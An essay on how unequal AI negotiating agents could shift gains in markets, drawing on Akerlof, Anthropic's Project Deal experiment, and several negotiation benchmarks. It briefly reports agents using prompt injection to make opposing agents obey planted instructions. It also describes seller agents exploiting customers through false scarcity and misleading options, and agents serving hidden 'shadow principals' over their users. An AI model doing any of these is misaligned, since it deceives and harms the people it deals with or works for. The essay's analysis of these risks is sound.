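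The principle of comparative advantage also assumes that the strong party respects the weak party's property. In the example, the strong party gains one unit a day from trade. If it instead took three of the weak party's four units of food, it would save three units of its own output, so it would gain more from robbery than from trade if enforcing the robbery took less than two units a day. Courts, police and the prospect of resistance normally make robbery take more than this, but Hume's powerless creatures had none of these protections.

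Finally, each side must be able to tell whether a deal benefits it. A skilled negotiator might persuade the weak party to sell each unit of food for 0.2 units of research. The weak party would then get 0.4 units of research for two units of food, when it could have produced 0.5 units of research itself in the time it took to produce the food. Nobody has robbed it, and it agreed to the sale, but it is worse off than if it had not traded.

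### When the seller knows more

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that unequal knowledge can destroy a market. Suppose the values owners place on their used cars are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers can't tell. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. A lower price drives away the owners of the best remaining cars, so the average car is again worth less to a buyer than its price, and this repeats until no cars are for sale.

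Owners of good cars lose too, because buyers can't tell their cars from bad ones. Sellers who know more than their customers therefore have a reason to prove they are honest. They can offer a warranty, for example, which costs them little if the car is good but a lot if it is bad.

The market collapses in Akerlof's example because buyers know that they lack information. Buyers who don't realise this keep trading and lose money. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition encourages companies to exploit such mistakes, because if one company doesn't use a profitable trick, another will. People make these mistakes even in ordinary purchases such as gym memberships. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members with monthly contracts paid more than $17 per visit on average, although they could have bought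 a pass for $10 a visit. Many had probably expected to exercise more than they did.

A more capable seller could find more of these weaknesses and exploit them more cheaply. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues warn in *Agentic Inequality* (2025) that companies' AI agents could use false scarcity, hidden information and misleading menus of options faster and on a larger scale than any human sales team could. A seller who controls what customers see may be able to sway them without lying, as the prosecutor did by deciding which tests to order.

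### Project Deal

People might protect themselves by sending their own AI agents to bargain for them, but the outcome would then depend on whose agent is better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025, with $100 each to spend. Claude first interviewed the employees, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

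Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents used Opus. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Participants learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after completing a survey.

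| Measure | Difference when Opus represented someone instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.1 more per person |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |

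The effect on price was about a fifth of the median sale price of $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The average participant in the real market made about five deals, so at these rates a weaker agent would have cost them about $13 in worse prices and would also have missed some deals.

The participants did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06. This is understandable, because someone who pays $14 for a used lamp has no particular reason to think that a better agent would have got it for $12.

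Anthropic also asked participants to rank what they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. In a group this small, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so the result does not establish that people were indifferent. They may also have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. A lower price would matter little to the participant whose agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

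This was a small pilot with volunteers from Anthropic, which made both agents. They traded cheap goods with colleagues in a market that the company had not made especially competitive, and only 52 of them finished the survey. The price comparisons also include only completed deals, so some of Opus's apparent bargaining skill may have been skill at finding keen buyers. People would probably take more care over a house than over a lamp, but they would also have much more to lose, and companies would have a stronger reason than colleagues to exploit them. The participants liked the service, and 46% said they would pay for something similar.

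### Other contests between unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They tested nine language models, each as both buyer and seller, and compared the prices with those agreed between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators. The average price was 1–2% higher when a weaker model acted for the buyer and 7–14% lower when a weaker model acted for the seller. Sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger percentage than prices. If a shop buys something for $80 and sells it for $100, a 14% price cut reduces its profit from $20 to $6, a fall of 70%.

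In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, whereas in Project Deal the two losses were about equal. List prices may explain the difference. When both agents in the benchmark were strong, they settled about 6% below the list price, so a buyer who did not haggle at all would have paid only about 6–7% more. Sellers had no such limit on their losses unless they followed their instruction never to sell below cost.

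Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with bargaining skill. The worst model exceeded the buyer's budget in 12% of cases. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price. In a separate test of six models from one family, larger models negotiated better than smaller ones. All these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may make fewer obvious mistakes. But a gap could remain if companies kept better models for themselves or for customers who paid more.

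*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere, and the buyer could get a similar one for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. They depended heavily on who had written the instructions, while using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

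Project Deal had nearly the opposite result. The choice of model affected prices, but telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Differences in the tasks and instructions may explain this. In Project Deal, agents had to find partners and value more than 500 unusual items. This gives a more capable model more chances to do well than dividing a known sum does. Anthropic also based the agents' instructions on a short chat, whereas participants in Imas and colleagues' study wrote a full strategy and could test it as often as they liked. If this explanation is right, giving everyone the same model would still leave a gap between people who are good and bad at instructing it. An agent that interviewed its user well might close some of that gap.

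In a much larger contest, MIT Sloan reports, people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that friendly behaviour, such as expressing gratitude and asking questions, was associated with reaching more deals, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some agents used prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message in the hope that the other agent would obey them. An agent vulnerable to this can lose badly even if it bargains well.

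People might not let an agent close deals alone. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that earlier studies of negotiation between agents ignored how much control the user keeps. A user who had to approve every purchase could block one that went over budget. But if Project Deal is a guide, most users would approve deals only slightly worse than those a better agent would have found.

### What cheaper transactions could change

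In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about AI agents because they expect the agents to cut the cost of searching for products, negotiating and drawing up contracts. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient outcome whoever held the rights at the start.

Some of these savings would help the weaker side most. Someone who buys a house once a decade usually faces people who sell houses every day, but an AI agent could draw on experience from millions of sales. It could negotiate with many landlords at once and start months before its user needed a flat. An agent choosing a gym or phone contract could take into account how much its user had used such services before, which would make it harder for companies to profit from customers' optimism about their own habits.

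Goldstein and Salib likewise expect AI to make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and monitor whether people keep their promises. This would address the problem in Akerlof's market. If buyers' agents could work out what each car was worth, an owner who valued a good car at $10,000 could sell it for up to $15,000, and every other car could find a buyer too.

But sellers will have agents too. Shahidi and colleagues expect companies to develop more sophisticated ways to hide their real prices. They note that many economists predicted the internet would make the price of a given product nearly the same everywhere, and that this mostly did not happen. Making transactions easier can also overwhelm a market. For example, when job seekers use AI to send out hundreds of tailored applications, employers struggle to find the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would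 be better off overall. They also set superintelligent AI aside, so their case for optimism covers only moderate gaps in ability.

How much agents help the weaker side will depend partly on how hard it is to check a seller's claims. A basic agent can compare the price of the same fridge at fifty shops about as well as an advanced one, but it may be much worse at finding a damaging clause in a 300-page insurance contract that an advanced agent wrote.

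Competition between sellers can protect buyers even if their agents bargain badly. Suppose an item costs $10 to supply and is worth $20 to a buyer. A single seller with a very skilled negotiator might get $19 for it. If two sellers offer the same item, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $10, and the buyer only has to choose the cheaper one. This works less well if buyers cannot compare quality. Competition can also fail because pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, according to research that Sharp and colleagues cite.

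Competition also has to last. Goldstein and Salib point out that Standard Oil and US Steel once dominated their industries but do not dominate world markets today. High prices encouraged others to invent substitutes, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. But an AI company can use its AI to develop better AI, whereas Standard Oil could not use oil to design its next refinery. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about companies that use AI than about a company whose lead in AI keeps growing.

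### Protecting the weaker side

One remedy is to give everyone access to a good agent. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A free basic agent would address only the first. Several ordinary agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, particularly if they differ, but a rich user can usually afford more of them too. People with little money are also likely to rely on their agents most, so they would suffer most from unreliable ones.

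If everyone tries to have the best agent, much of the money they spend may be wasted. Suppose a premium agent costs $2 more per deal than a basic one and wins its user an extra $2.50 from anyone with a basic agent. Each side is better off upgrading whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, their advantages cancel out and each has spent $2 for nothing. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) argues for mediating these choices because each agent's results depend on which agents other people choose. Upgrading is not always wasteful, though, since the better agents in Project Deal also completed more deals.

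*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals for reducing inequality between agents: a guaranteed basic service, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Strict matching by ability would prevent many useful trades, because a shopper with a basic agent could not buy from a company with an advanced one. A better version might require the company to use an agent no more capable than the customer's. But a regulator would have to check that the company had not used its advanced model to plan the basic agent's strategy.

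Disclosure could help people choose an agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a shopping platform or advertisers. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* adds that users can't see whether an agent got them the best offer or has an incentive to promote sponsored products. Shahidi and colleagues compare agents that users bring with them to agents that a platform lends its customers. The platform's agent may work better on its own site, but it is more likely to steer customers towards whatever profits the platform. A law could require companies to disclose payments for promoting products and platforms to admit outside agents.

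Disclosing who pays an agent would not reveal whether it bargains well. Project Deal suggests that customers cannot judge this from their own purchases, so a regulator that waited for complaints might receive very few. But Anthropic detected the gap between Opus and Haiku by comparing the prices of just 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. A consumer organisation could run a similar comparison by sending several agents to buy the same products and publishing the prices they paid.

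Fixed prices would remove the bargaining gap, since everyone would pay the same however good their agent was. They would also stop companies from charging each customer the most they are willing to pay. But some people would lose discounts. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, agents with small budgets bargained harder and got larger reductions. Fixed prices also would not prevent hidden defects or harmful contract terms.

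Existing consumer law deals with some of these problems, but lawmakers did not write it with AI agents in mind. In the European Union, people who buy online usually have 14 days to cancel without giving a reason, which helps only if they notice a problem in time. EU law also protects consumers from unfair terms they had no chance to negotiate, but a seller might argue that this protection does not cover a term negotiated by two agents. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, but it lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not for a bad price that an agent accepted.

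More information or more time to think helps a buyer less as the gap in ability widens. Laws can instead ban certain terms or limit what a seller may charge, as many countries do for loans. Such rules can protect even a buyer who does not understand the deal, but only if regulators can recognise harmful deals and sellers have to obey the rules.
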